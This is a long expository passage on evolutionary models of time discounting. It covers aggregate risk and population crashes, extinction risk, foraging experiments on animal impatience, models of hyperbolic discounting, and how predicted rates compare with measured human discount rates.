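Most of the models so far assume individual risk, where deaths are independent, so the share of people who survive hardly changes from year to year. Droughts, epidemics and harsh winters are aggregate risks, because they endanger everyone in the same year. Robson and Samuelson showed that aggregate risk can push the discount rate above the sum of population growth and mortality.

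### Why shared luck slows growth

*Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) compares two populations in which everyone reproduces alone and has an even chance of having no children or two. In one, each person's luck is independent, so a large population stays about the same size. In the other, everyone has the same luck, so the population either doubles or disappears each generation. After ten generations, it has one chance in 1,024 of having survived, and if it has, it is 1,024 times its original size. The average population size over all possible histories stays constant, but almost every history ends in extinction.

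The same thing happens less dramatically if people have either one child or two. With independent luck, the population multiplies by 1.5 each generation. With shared luck, there are four equally likely outcomes after two generations, in which the population is 1, 2, 2 or 4 times its original size. The average is 2.25, or 1.5², but the typical result is 2. Over many generations, the population stays the same size in about half of them and doubles in the other half, so it typically grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per generation.

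The figure of 1.5 is the arithmetic mean of one and two, and 1.41 is their geometric mean. The arithmetic mean applies to independent luck because the children of lucky and unlucky parents add up within each generation. The geometric mean applies to shared luck because it varies only between generations, and growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A type with shared luck typically shrinks by 6 percent per generation relative to a type with independent luck. After fifty generations, its relative numbers have fallen to about a twentieth of their starting level.

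Robson and Samuelson prove that shared variation in survival also cannot speed up long-run growth in a population with many ages, as long as each year's conditions are independent of the last. Growth can be faster when they are not independent. In their example, an animal breeds only at age two and has eight young in a good year and none in a bad one. If good and bad years alternate, animals that reach age two in good years multiply by eight every two years, compared with four if every year were average.

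### Disasters that spare no age

If a disaster lowers everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion, newborns included, the trade-off between a birth this year and a birth next year stays at Φ, the factor by which the population would multiply if nobody died. The same is true of any other change in mortality that affects all ages equally.

Disasters do reduce long-run growth, however. If births stay the same, the discount rate doesn't change while growth falls, so the discount rate ends up higher than growth plus average mortality. Robson and Samuelson's result is

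discount rate = long-run growth − average of ln(survival)

Adding growth and average mortality would instead give

long-run growth − ln(average survival)

The two are equal if survival is the same every year. Otherwise, the discount rate is higher, because averaging logarithms gives more weight to very bad years.

For example, suppose that 98 percent of people survive in 99 years out of 100, but 14 percent survive in the other year. Average survival is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.14, or 0.9716, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.9 percent. The average logarithm of survival is 0.99 × ln 0.98 + 0.01 × ln 0.14, or −0.040. If the population doesn't grow in the long run, the discount rate is therefore 4.0 percent.

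The table compares this population with one that has the same average survival but no disasters.

| | Independent deaths only | One crash per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in an ordinary year | 0.9716 | 0.98 |
| Survival in a crash year | – | 0.14 |
| Growth in an ordinary year | 0 | 1.9% |
| Long-run growth | 0 | 0 |
| Discount rate | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Value now of one birth in 20 years | 0.56 | 0.45 |

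The population with crashes grows almost sevenfold in 99 years, then falls back to its original size in a single year. It needs more births than the other population to replace these losses. According to Collins, the growth rate in good times is what matters. In an ordinary year, a woman who delays a birth has a 2.0 percent risk of dying, and the rest of the population grows by 1.9 percent while she waits. These add up to her discount rate of 4.0 percent, allowing for rounding.

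### How high crashes could push the rate

People seem much less patient than the models predict, with measured discount rates often above 10 percent. Robson and Samuelson hoped aggregate risk would help explain the gap, but disasters that strike all ages equally cannot push the predicted rate above ln Φ, and Φ depends only on births.

*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) estimates where this limit lies for humans. If women have 0.1 daughters a year from age 15 for as long as they live, growth and mortality add up to 4.8 percent. If they stop at 45, after three daughters, the sum is 3.8 percent. A discount rate of 10 percent would require about fourteen daughters, or 28 children, per woman.

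Crashes could therefore explain a rate of about 4 percent instead of 2 or 3 percent, but not one of 10 percent. More frequent crashes could not explain the higher rate either, because a population with human birth rates could not recover from them.

### What the argument needs from prehistory

Robson and Samuelson cite Gurven and Kaplan's observation that present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2 percent a year. The human population could not have grown that fast for long, since even 1 percent a year would multiply it by about 21,000 in a thousand years. Either those groups are unlike our ancestors, or prehistoric populations grew steadily between occasional crashes.

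Gurven and Davison tested explanations of this kind in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, using data on ten small-scale human societies and five groups of wild chimpanzees. According to UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox*, they found that periodic catastrophes could explain the puzzle if average fertility and mortality had also been slightly different in the past. Higher mortality at all ages would leave the discount rate unchanged, but lower fertility would reduce it. If lower fertility cut ordinary growth from 1.9 to 1 percent, the rate in the example would fall from 4.0 to about 3 percent.

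Gurven and Davison inferred past catastrophes from modern birth and death rates, and direct evidence is harder to find. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* notes that few historical records of hunter-gatherer numbers cover more than a few decades, and describes simulations in which populations rise and fall with their food supply. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* cites research suggesting that booms and busts, including local extinctions, were common among prehistoric foragers in many regions. But a fall in numbers does not by itself support Robson and Samuelson's argument, because a population can also shrink slowly through a lack of births.

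The argument also depends on who died. If a famine kills infants but spares their mothers, women who put off having a child do better than women who have just had one. Selection would then favour more patience than the formula predicts. Skeletons from a mass death could help show whether the victims had the same mix of ages as the living population.

The disasters must also have been widespread. Suppose that each disaster struck a single band, and that a genetic type lived in hundreds of bands. About one band in a hundred would crash each year, so the type would lose a steady 2.8 percent of its members annually. For the type, this is the same as individual risk, and the discount rate in a constant population would be 2.9 percent. Local extinctions are therefore weaker evidence for the argument than a drought or epidemic that affected a whole region.

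### Disasters that strike some ages harder

An epidemic may be worst for the old and a new predator worst for the young. Robson and Samuelson add small age-specific shocks like these to their model. The shocks vary by the same amount at each age but do not all strike together. With them, the discount rate falls with age.

To see why, suppose a type has 2/3 of a birth at age 1, 4/3 at age 2 and 8/3 at age 3. Φ is 2, and each age contributes a third of the type's growth. All of that growth depends on newborns surviving to age 1, two thirds on survival from age 1 to 2, and one third on survival from age 2 to 3. Separate shocks hit survival at each stage, so growth is steadier when it depends less on any one stage.

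Delaying a birth from age 1 to age 2 makes the type rely even more heavily on survival between those ages. Delaying a birth from age 2 to age 3 adds to a smaller risk and does more to spread risk across the stages, so the later delay needs less compensation. If the shocks are independent and each has a standard deviation of 30 percent of average survival, Robson and Samuelson's approximation gives a trade-off of 1.99 between ages 1 and 2, and 1.96 between ages 2 and 3. The decline is small even though the shocks are fairly large. Their proof requires that shocks at different ages be imperfectly correlated, because risk can't be spread across ages if the shocks are perfectly correlated.

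Robson and Samuelson call this pattern a present bias, but it causes no preference reversals because, as in Rogers's model, the discount rate depends on age, not delay.

They also found a case in which the discount rate rises with age. In this case the shocks kill only newborns, and newborns with mothers of different ages face partly separate shocks. This might happen if older mothers are larger and can feed their young better. Mothers have the same number of births at every age, but there are more young mothers (assuming Φ is above 1), so most newborns have young mothers. Delaying births moves some newborns out of the largest group, which spreads the risk. The groups become more similar in size as mothers get older, so the benefit of delay shrinks and the discount rate rises. Robson and Samuelson present this case as a limit on their result and do not claim it is realistic.

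### Averaging survival or averaging death rates

In the example with one crash per century, the gap between 2.9 and 4.0 percent depends on how we average mortality. Suppose people die continuously through the crash year. To leave 14 percent alive at the end, the death rate has to be 197 percent a year. A rate above 100 percent is possible because it applies to a shrinking number of survivors. The average of this rate and 99 ordinary rates of 2.0 percent is 4.0 percent. With mortality measured this way, growth plus average mortality equals the discount rate.

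*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) models populations in continuous time. In this model, variation in birth and death rates shared by the whole population gives the same long-run growth as individual variation with the same average rates. Heller and Robson (2021) state that this holds only if fertility and mortality do not depend on age.

Robson and Samuelson (2019) argue that the two results do not conflict, because they compare the same risk with different safe alternatives. If everyone's chance of survival is 0.9 in half of all years and 0.4 in the other half, the population grows as if survival were always 0.6. This is lower than the average chance of survival, 0.65, but it equals the annual chance of survival under a constant death rate set to the average instantaneous rate.

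The prediction is 4.0 percent under either description. An anthropologist who visited the population in ordinary years could get this figure by adding the growth and death rates she observed. She would get the wrong figure if she combined the ordinary death rate of 2.0 percent with the long-run growth rate of zero, because the ordinary death rate leaves out the crashes that keep long-run growth at zero.

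In their 2019 paper, Robson and Samuelson also study how age affects attitudes to shared risks that change rarely and last a long time. They find that variation in fertility at young ages speeds up population growth, compared with constant fertility at the average level, while variation at older ages slows it down. When the young become more fertile, the population grows faster and the share of young individuals rises, so more individuals have the higher fertility. When the old become more fertile, faster growth reduces their share. If fertility and mortality are the same at every age, the dividing line is the average age of the population, which is 25 years when the growth and mortality rates add up to 4 percent a year.

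They suggest that this might explain why many people leave the stock market as they get older, since a crash hurts all investors at once. *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity* (Robson and Orr, 2021) applies an evolved dislike of shared risk to the related puzzle of why people buy fewer shares than their caution in other matters would suggest. Both results concern which risks people accept rather than how long they are willing to wait, so neither is a new estimate of the discount rate.

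### When nobody survives

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider disasters that leave no survivors. In their model, humanity has a chance M of going extinct in each period, and each person has a separate chance m of dying. They calculate the discount factor for an individual who cares only about her own consumption, for a dynasty that values all its members equally, and for a genetic lineage. In the lineage, a birth only partly replaces the genes lost in a death, to a degree α between zero and one.

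The table shows the resulting discount rates for a constant population in which m is 2 percent a year and α is one half.

| Whose future counts | Discount factor | Rate if M is 0.1% | Rate if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Dynasty | 1 − M | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Births can offset individual deaths, fully in a dynasty and partly in a genetic lineage, but nothing can offset extinction. A higher extinction risk therefore raises all three rates by the same amount.

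Growiec and Prettner add up expected satisfaction and do not model competition between types. In their model, population growth therefore makes a dynasty more patient, because it will have more members to enjoy future benefits. In Robson and Samuelson's model, growth makes individuals less patient, because their competitors multiply while they wait.

Natural selection should also treat extinction differently from a crash. After a crash, the survivors' descendants have to rebuild the population, and the high birth rate this requires raises the discount rate. Extinction kills patient and impatient types alike and leaves no descendants, so it can't favor either type. Robson and Samuelson therefore judge a type by how fast it grows if it escapes extinction. If a population stays constant for as long as it exists and loses 2.9 percent of its members a year, its evolved discount rate is 2.9 percent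 whether its annual risk of extinction is 0.1 or 1 percent. Some types might be more likely to die out than others, but Robson and Samuelson point out that rare mutations from one type to another would make the types survive or die out together.

Growiec and Prettner's result is therefore about how people might respond to a danger they know of, such as climate change, pandemics or advanced AI. They argue that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become less patient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. They make an exception for people who are convinced that a particular measure would reduce the risk.

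Their argument also depends on the risk being permanent. Take a dynasty of constant size that gets the same satisfaction every year it survives. If the risk of extinction is always 1 percent a year, a dynasty that reaches next year can expect 100 more years, so removing this year's risk is worth 1 percent of that, or one year of satisfaction. If the risk is always 0.1 percent, the dynasty can expect 1,000 more years, and removing this year's risk is again worth one year. But if the risk is 1 percent this year and 0.1 percent from then on, removing this year's risk is worth ten years. People who expect a high risk to be temporary have more reason to pay for protection against it, even though the risk makes them discount the future more this year.

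## Short delays: foraging, interruption and changes of mind

Population growth and mortality can explain discounting over years, but not over seconds. If half of all jays died each year, a jay would have about one chance in 4.5 million of dying during a ten-second wait for food. Yet Blanchard and Hayden (2015) note in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* that laboratory animals often value food only half as much when it is delayed by a few seconds.

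Biologists have looked for the reason in how animals find food. An animal that waits for one meal can't search for another, and something may interrupt it before the meal arrives. The animal may also follow a simple rule that works in the wild but fails in the laboratory.

### Lost foraging time

Most foraging models assume that animals maximize their energy gain per unit of time over the long run, as Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) explain in their work on starlings. Under this assumption, a delay makes food less valuable even when the food is certain to arrive, because the animal could have used the time to find food elsewhere.

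A woodpecker faces this trade-off each time it decides whether to leave a tree. The longer it stays, the harder the remaining insects are to find. If the amount it finds grows with the square root of the time it spends there, it does best to stay for as long as the flight to the next tree takes. When trees are far apart, it should search each one more thoroughly. *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) reports strong evidence from many species that animals stay longer when the next patch of food is further away.

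Laboratory tests of patience give a different result. In a typical test, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and then waits for the next trial. The table compares 2 units of food after 2 seconds with 4 units after 10 seconds, with trials 30 seconds apart.

| | 2 units after 2 seconds | 4 units after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time from one trial to the next | 32 seconds | 40 seconds |
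| Food per minute | 3.75 | 6 |
| Food per hour | 225 | 360 |
| Food per second of delay, ignoring the gap | 1 | 0.4 |

An animal that always waits gets 60 percent more food, and waiting would bring in more food with any gap longer than 6 seconds. But Stevens and Stephens report that pigeons and rats commonly take the small reward even when waiting for the large one would bring more food in the long run, and that the length of the gap has almost no effect on their choices. The animals behave as if they compared only the figures in the last row. This short-term rule also fits data from starlings and from small monkeys called cotton-top tamarins.

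The same rule produces a preference reversal. If both rewards come ten seconds later, the animal compares 2 units in 12 seconds (0.17 per second) with 4 units in 20 seconds (0.20 per second) and chooses the larger reward. Pigeons did much the same in *Preference Reversal* (1981). They all preferred a small reward after a hundredth of a second to a larger one after 4 seconds. When the experimenters lengthened both delays, every bird chose the larger reward on most or all trials.

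### Blue jays in a patch

In 2001, David Stephens and Dack Anderson proposed that selection has not removed a rule that loses so much food because the rule works well for the choice animals usually face, whether to stay or leave. They tested blue jays on the same trade-off in two forms, which Stevens and Stephens describe.

In the standard form, a jay waited through the gap between trials, then chose either two pellets after a short delay or four after a longer one. In the patch form, it waited for the same gap, hopped forward to a perch and received two pellets after the short delay. It could then leave, which started a new trial, or stay a little longer for two more pellets. Leaving gave the same food in the same time as choosing the small reward, and staying gave the same as choosing the large one. The experimenters ran twelve versions of each form, with different gaps and delays.

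In the patch form, the jays mostly stayed when staying gave more food in the long run and left when it didn't. When the difference was large, they strongly preferred the better option. In the standard form, they responded only weakly to the long-run rate and often took the small reward when waiting would have given them more food in the long run.

The example in the table shows how one rule could lead to both results. In its patch form, the animal has already received 2 units and can get 2 more by staying another 8 seconds, which is 0.25 units per second. If it leaves, its next 2 units are 32 seconds away, which is 0.06 units per second. An animal that considers only the next food will therefore stay, and staying is also better in the long run. The two comparisons always agree. If b₁ is the first portion, T the time needed to reach it (including the gap), b₂ the second portion and t₂ the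 extra wait, then

(b₁ + b₂)/(T + t₂) > b₁/T exactly when b₂/t₂ > b₁/T

The left-hand comparison uses long-run rates, and the right-hand one covers only the time up to the next portion. In a patch, the short-term comparison includes the gap because an animal that leaves has to wait through it before eating again. In the standard form, the gap comes after the food, so the short-term comparison leaves it out.

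A short-sighted rule may even work better than a far-sighted one in practice. Animals judge short intervals more accurately than long ones, so they can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 from 13. Stevens and Stephens point out that an animal that adds the gap to both delays has to compare longer intervals, so it will make more mistakes.

Later evidence supports the contrast between the two tasks better than it supports the single rule. In *Choice and context*, Stephens and McLinn tested whether blue jays use the same rule in both tasks. As the rule predicts, jays in a patch were more likely to stay when the total time to the first food was longer, and it made no difference how much of that time came before the patch appeared. But the results as a whole did not support the "same rule" hypothesis, and the jays may use different rules for the two tasks.

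Blanchard and Hayden gave four rhesus monkeys a computerised patch task mixed in with a standard choice task. The monkeys were significantly more patient in the patch task. Equations for the best time to leave a patch predicted their behaviour in that task well without any fitted parameters, while the discount rate inferred from their standard choices predicted it poorly. A monkey that was unusually patient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be patient in the other.

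This makes it hard to infer an animal's time preference from the standard task. Fawcett and colleagues argue that animals rarely face such choices in nature, and that researchers should first find rules that work in realistic surroundings and then ask how those rules perform in the laboratory. Researchers still use the standard task. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, experimenters gave lemurs a choice between a sixteenth of a grape or peanut immediately and half of one after 15 or 30 seconds, with 30 seconds between trials. Ignoring eating time, a lemur that always waited 30 seconds for the larger piece would get four times as much food per minute as one that always took the smaller piece.

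### Gum and insects

Even if the standard task is a poor measure of patience in general, differences between species on the same task still need an explanation. *The Ecology and Evolution of Patience in Two New World Monkeys* (Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser, 2005) compared common marmosets with cotton-top tamarins. The two species have similar bodies, brains, lifespans and family lives. But in the wild, marmosets spend about 70 percent of their feeding time on tree gum, which they get by scratching the bark and waiting for the sap to flow. A close relative of the cotton-top tamarin spends 14 percent of its feeding time on gum. Tamarins eat more insects, which they have to catch before the insects escape.

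Five marmosets and six tamarins chose between two tools. Pulling one gave them two food pellets immediately, and pulling the other gave them six after a delay. Each session had ten trials. If an animal preferred the six pellets, the experimenters lengthened the delay by a second for the next session, and if it preferred the two pellets, they shortened it. After 15 to 32 sessions, they found the delay at which each animal valued the two options equally.

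Tamarins waited an average of 7.9 seconds and marmosets 14.4 seconds. Even the most patient tamarin, at 9.8 seconds, waited less than the least patient marmoset, at 10.0. All the animals were born in captivity and had never had to forage in this way, which suggests that the difference is inherited.

Stevens and colleagues compared these delays with the short-term rule, this time counting the time an animal needs to eat. A marmoset takes 8.4 seconds to get and eat two pellets, and 18.5 seconds to eat six. It would get food at the same rate from both options if the six pellets came after 6.7 seconds (the published figure is 6.6). Marmosets waited more than twice that long. For tamarins, the published prediction is 8.6 seconds, close to how long they waited, and Stevens and colleagues conclude that selection probably made marmosets more patient rather than making tamarins less patient. But the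 average eating times they give for tamarins imply a prediction of 5.3 seconds. They may have calculated the published figure separately for each animal. If 5.3 is the better figure, tamarins were also more patient than the rule predicts.

Comparing two species can't establish that diet causes patience, because any other difference between them could explain the result equally well. Marmosets might also simply value six pellets more than three times as much as two, though Stevens and colleagues consider this unlikely. Paglieri and Addessi (2011), in *Why Capuchins Monkeys (Cebus apella) Have the Patience of a Saint*, found that capuchins were more patient than marmosets and tamarins and about as patient as chimpanzees and bonobos. They count this in favour of the feeding explanation, and suggest that capuchins' use of tools might be responsible. According to Innovations Report's *Primates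 and patience*, a chimpanzee will wait more than two minutes for six grapes, while a black lemur will take two grapes immediately rather than wait more than 15 seconds.

Stevens and Stephens cite a finding that fits the idea of lost foraging time more directly. Bonobos live where food is more plentiful than it is for chimpanzees, so they miss out on more food while waiting, and in repeated tests they were less patient than chimpanzees.

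### Interruptions

Waiting is also risky if a rival might steal the food or a predator might appear. If interruptions come at a constant rate λ, an animal has a chance e^(−λt) of still getting its reward after a delay t, so it should discount exponentially at the rate λ. In *Hyperbolic discounting*, Said (2018) values an offer that has a 60 percent chance of being honoured at 60 percent of the reward.

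The risk of interruption can explain a preference for 2 units after 2 seconds over 4 after 10 in a single choice only if the chance of interruption during the extra 8 seconds is at least one half, which means at least one interruption every twelve seconds on average. Stevens and Stephens think this is probably much higher than the rates in nature, though they add that hardly anyone has measured the natural rates.

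The experiment in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis* exposed captive blue jays to interruptions while they waited, which earlier demonstrations of animal impatience had not done. Stevens and Stephens report that neither birds nor people chose the sooner reward more often when experimenters interrupted them. This is evidence against the idea that animals adjust their patience to the interruptions they experience. It is weaker evidence against the idea that animals inherit a level of impatience that reflects how often their ancestors were interrupted, because a few weeks in a laboratory would not change an inherited trait.

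A constant risk of interruption also can't explain why the pigeons switched when both delays grew longer, because it leads to exponential discounting.

### A risk of unknown size

Sozou found that the shape of discounting changes if the risk is constant but its size is unknown. The earlier example with safe and dangerous places concerned an animal's own risk of death. Here the risk is that the reward will disappear, and any rate is possible, though high rates are less likely than low ones. If k is the average rate, the probability density of a particular rate λ is

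(1/k) e^(−λ/k)

For each λ, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is e^(−λt). To get the overall chance, we average over all the possible rates:

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ÷ (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Integrating from zero to infinity gives the hyperbolic formula from the beginning of the report, with k in place of α. The curve flattens because high rates of loss reduce the chance of survival mainly in the first few days, and the low rates dominate the average over longer delays.

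If k is 0.1 per day, 15 units in ten days are worth 15/(1 + 1), or 7.5, so 10 units now are better. If both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, the 10 units are worth 10/(1 + 3), or 2.5, and the 15 units are worth 15/(1 + 4), or 3, so the larger reward is better.

The agent doesn't change its mind after thirty days, because if the rewards are still there, it has learned that the risk is probably low. By Bayes' rule, the average rate after s days without a loss is k/(1 + ks), which is 0.025 per day when s is 30. The 15 units are then worth 15/(1 + 0.25), or 12, so the agent still prefers them.

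| | Value of 10 units on day 30 | Value of 15 units on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on day 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Judged on day 30, with the estimate updated | 10 | 12 |
| Judged on day 30, with the old estimate | 10 | 7.5 |

An agent would switch only if it ignored the thirty days of safety. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) made this criticism of Sozou's model in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, where they argue that the agent should become even more determined to wait. In this example, though, the larger reward is worth 1.2 times as much as the smaller one at both dates, so the agent's relative preference for it does not change.

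Sozou's model can still explain why someone makes different choices about two separate offers. A stranger who offers 10 units today or 15 in ten days has no record of keeping promises, so the original estimate of 0.1 applies and taking the 10 is sensible. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that writers use "hyperbolic discounting" both for such differences between offers and for changes of mind about a single offer. Sozou's model does not explain the changes of mind.

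*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides his account into two assumptions that researchers can test in people. The first is that the perceived chance of getting a reward falls with delay as 1/(1 + kt), and the second is that people value the reward at exactly that chance times its size. The title indicates that the first assumption held. The second is more demanding because it rules out any effect of simply disliking the wait.

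### Fruit that may ripen early

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, real changes of mind arise because the date of the reward is uncertain. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more and will probably ripen later, but either fruit might ripen early. Crows may arrive at any time and eat everything, so the bird has a reason to prefer fruit that ripens soon.

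For example, suppose the raspberries are worth 10 units and the blackberries 15. The raspberries will be ripe by day 10 and the blackberries by day 20, and each has a 4 percent chance of ripening on any day before then. The crows come at a constant rate of 0.1 per day. The table shows the value of each bush if nothing has ripened and no crows have come.

| Day | Value of raspberries | Value of blackberries | Expected extra wait for blackberries |
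|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.0 days |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 5.0 days |
| 6 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 days |
| 9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.3 days |

At first, the blackberries have an 80 percent chance of ripening before day 20, so the bird expects to wait only four days longer for them than for the raspberries. Each day that nothing ripens makes an early meal less likely. This matters less for the raspberries, which will be ripe soon anyway, so the expected extra wait for the blackberries grows. During the sixth day, the bird switches to the raspberries.

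The bird gains by switching, so it isn't giving in to temptation, and on day 0 it would have no reason to prevent the switch. To explain self-defeating impatience, Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that an animal can see how large a reward is and roughly when it will come, but not how likely it is to come early. Selection therefore gives the animal an urge to switch that suits the average situation. The animal still has this urge in an experiment where rewards always arrive exactly on time, and there switching makes it worse off.

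Dasgupta and Maskin compare their model with pigeon experiments from the 1970s in which a bird could choose the larger, later reward and then switch to the smaller one as it came closer. Pecking a third key at the start removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons used this key in the early rounds. Those that later pecked it regularly were mostly birds that had often switched, and many of them then waited for the larger reward. We would expect this from birds that have an inherited urge to switch and gradually learn that switching gets them less food. However, Dasgupta and Maskin knew of these results when they built the model, so the agreement is not an independent test.

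The result also depends on which berries can ripen early. If only the raspberries could, a day without ripe fruit would worsen the prospects of the raspberries alone and could make the blackberries relatively more attractive. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that some species may face choices of this kind and show no reversals. A proper test would have to examine the choices each species usually faces.

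Evidence from people is less favourable. The studies in *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) followed the same people over time instead of asking about near and distant rewards at one sitting. People who changed their minds switched to the smaller, sooner reward and to the larger, later one equally often. If they had become more impatient as the reward approached, as Dasgupta and Maskin's urge implies, they should have switched mostly to the sooner reward. An agent that updates its estimate of risk as Sozou's model requires would show no such trend.

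### Strong feelings about frequent choices

Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, explains conflicts between short-run and long-run interests without assuming uncertainty about whether or when a reward will come. Feelings guide an animal's choices best if they differ clearly between options, but no animal can feel strongly about every small difference. Netzer finds that satisfaction should therefore rise most steeply where an animal has to choose often and where mistakes most reduce its fitness.

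An animal may choose its next meal many times a day but seldom choose between food this month and food next year. We would then expect it to feel strongly about small differences in its next meal and less strongly about next year's supply. These feelings help with the frequent choices but may cause mistakes when the next meal conflicts with a long-term plan. Netzer argues that this kind of conflict makes choices inconsistent over time. His explanation would be easier to test if we knew how often our ancestors faced each kind of choice.

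### Risk or preference

Robson and Samuelson object that Sozou, like Dasgupta and Maskin, confuses what an agent wants with what it can get. Someone who takes 10 units now because she doubts that the 15 will arrive may be perfectly patient. If a reliable bank guaranteed the 15, she would wait. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, she would still take the 10 despite the guarantee, because selection has built past risks into the urge itself. Robson and Samuelson accept that evolution may have done this, but they first want to know whether they can explain impatience without it.

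They also object to the assumption in these models that animals maximise the total amount they consume. Their own model derives what agents maximise from population growth, and its agents discount later consumption even if it is certain.

Both objections matter for delays of years, but less for delays of seconds. Growth and mortality have almost no effect over seconds, so Robson and Samuelson's model offers no rival explanation there. Their version of present bias also depends on age and causes no reversals. Animals remain impatient even after hundreds of trials in which the food always comes, which is hard to explain as reasonable doubt about whether it will. An inherited urge or a short-sighted rule fits this better. It is less clear whether selection favoured the impatience itself. *When foragers discount the future* treats it as a possible adaptation to uncertainty, but does not rule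 out that it is simply a limit on how well animals forage.

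## Predicted rates compared with measured ones

Over delays of years and generations rather than seconds, the demographic models predict annual discount rates between zero and about 4 percent.

| Prediction | Annual rate | What someone gives up and gains |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule, constant population | 0 | A family's consumption now, for its later generations |
| Population growth plus mortality | 1 to 4% | A birth now, for a birth later |
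| Relatedness (Rogers) | About 2% | A mother's food now, for her daughter at the same age |
| Shared risk, one crash per century | About 4% | A birth now, for a birth later |

The range in the second row is hunter-gatherer mortality between the ages of ten and sixty, with population growth of about zero. Robson and Samuelson compare it with estimated discount rates for living people, which run as high as 12 to 20 percent a year. Someone with a rate of 2 percent would give up to $820 today to get $1,000 in ten years, while someone with a rate of 20 percent would give up to $162.

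### What the measurements capture

The estimates of 12 to 20 percent come from the economist Emily Lawrance, who inferred them from the spending of American families. Patient families put off spending, so their spending grows faster over time. The standard calculation is

discount rate = r − γg + ½γ²σ²

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the average growth of a family's spending, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as spending rises, and σ is the size of the unpredictable swings in spending. The last term is there because families with uncertain incomes also save as a precaution, which can look like patience.

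That term can dominate the result. Suppose the interest rate is 2 percent, spending grows by 1 percent a year, and γ is 2. The discount rate is then 2 percent if spending swings by 10 percent, but 8 percent if it swings by 20 percent. An economist who mistakes survey errors for real swings in spending will therefore conclude that families are much less patient than they are.

Experiments usually offer a choice between two sums of money. In one survey question that Lu and Wang use, people choose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Waiting earns 11.8 percent in a month, or about 280 percent a year with compounding, so every model in the table predicts that people will wait. Those who take the smaller sum may need it for rent or doubt that they would get the later payment. People with savings also don't have to spend the money when it arrives, so their choice may not show when they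 would rather consume.

Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in estimated discount rates, even within single studies. They blame both differences in how researchers ask the question and the assumption that one rate could describe choices people make for different reasons. If they are right, there is no single human discount rate for the models to match.

Comparisons between countries face the same difficulty. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. Choices between money now and more money later varied with a country's economic inequality and financial circumstances, but people with lower incomes did not differ significantly from others. Where prices rise quickly, taking the money now may be sensible because it loses value during the wait.

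Lu and Wang's model predicts that people who invest more in children will be more patient. Across 22 cultures, people discounted the future less where parents reported a stronger motive to care for their children (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.41, after adjusting for national income, but with so few cultures, one at least that strong would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

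Market interest rates look closer to the predictions, and Rogers cited this as support for his predicted rate of 2 percent. But his formula assumes that a daughter will be no richer than her mother was at the same age. If living standards grow by 1.5 percent a year and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, a mother who needs a 2.4 percent return in a static economy needs 3.9 percent in a growing one. A market rate of 2 percent would then be lower than his theory predicts.

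The real interest rate has fallen by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points per century since the late Middle Ages, according to Schmelzing's *Eight centuries of global real interest rates* (2020), whereas Rogers expected it to stay roughly constant. Faster growth in living standards should have pushed it up. Safer lending or more plentiful savings could explain the fall without any change in time preference, but either would make it harder to infer an evolved discount rate from market interest rates.

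### The pattern across ages

Differences between age groups test the models better than the average rate does. If a questionnaire overstates everyone's impatience by the same amount, those differences should remain.

Rogers expects the highest discount rates in young adults and the lowest in children, while Chu and colleagues expect a U-shaped curve with its lowest point around maturity. Robson and Samuelson also expect high rates in children and old people, who are the most likely to die, though they think the chance to help descendants may soften the rise in old age. Rogers supported his prediction with the high crime rates of young adults and with studies that found rapid discounting in college students and slow discounting in people near retirement. However, the students mostly answered questions about hypothetical choices, while researchers inferred the older people's patience from their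 savings, so the difference could come from the methods.

*Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023) combines 178 results from 105 articles, covering ages 6.7 to 83.1. Discounting falls slightly with age overall, but the best-fitting curve is a U with its lowest point at about 50. The U is steeper where people live shorter lives, which fits the idea that mortality contributes to the U shape.

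No model in this report predicted that whole curve in advance. Children's impatience counts against Rogers's prediction, although he was predicting how people value protection from danger and the studies mostly offered money. The curve reaches its lowest point about thirty years later than Chu and colleagues expected. Lu and Wang's model comes closer to the measured age, with a lowest point between ages 35 and 40 on average, but they developed the model after this meta-analysis appeared.

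In another meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined 50 articles covering 115,496 participants and found a correlation of −0.04 between age and discounting, which they consider trivial. If the ages in a sample have a standard deviation of twenty years, someone twenty years older than average would be only 0.04 standard deviations more patient.

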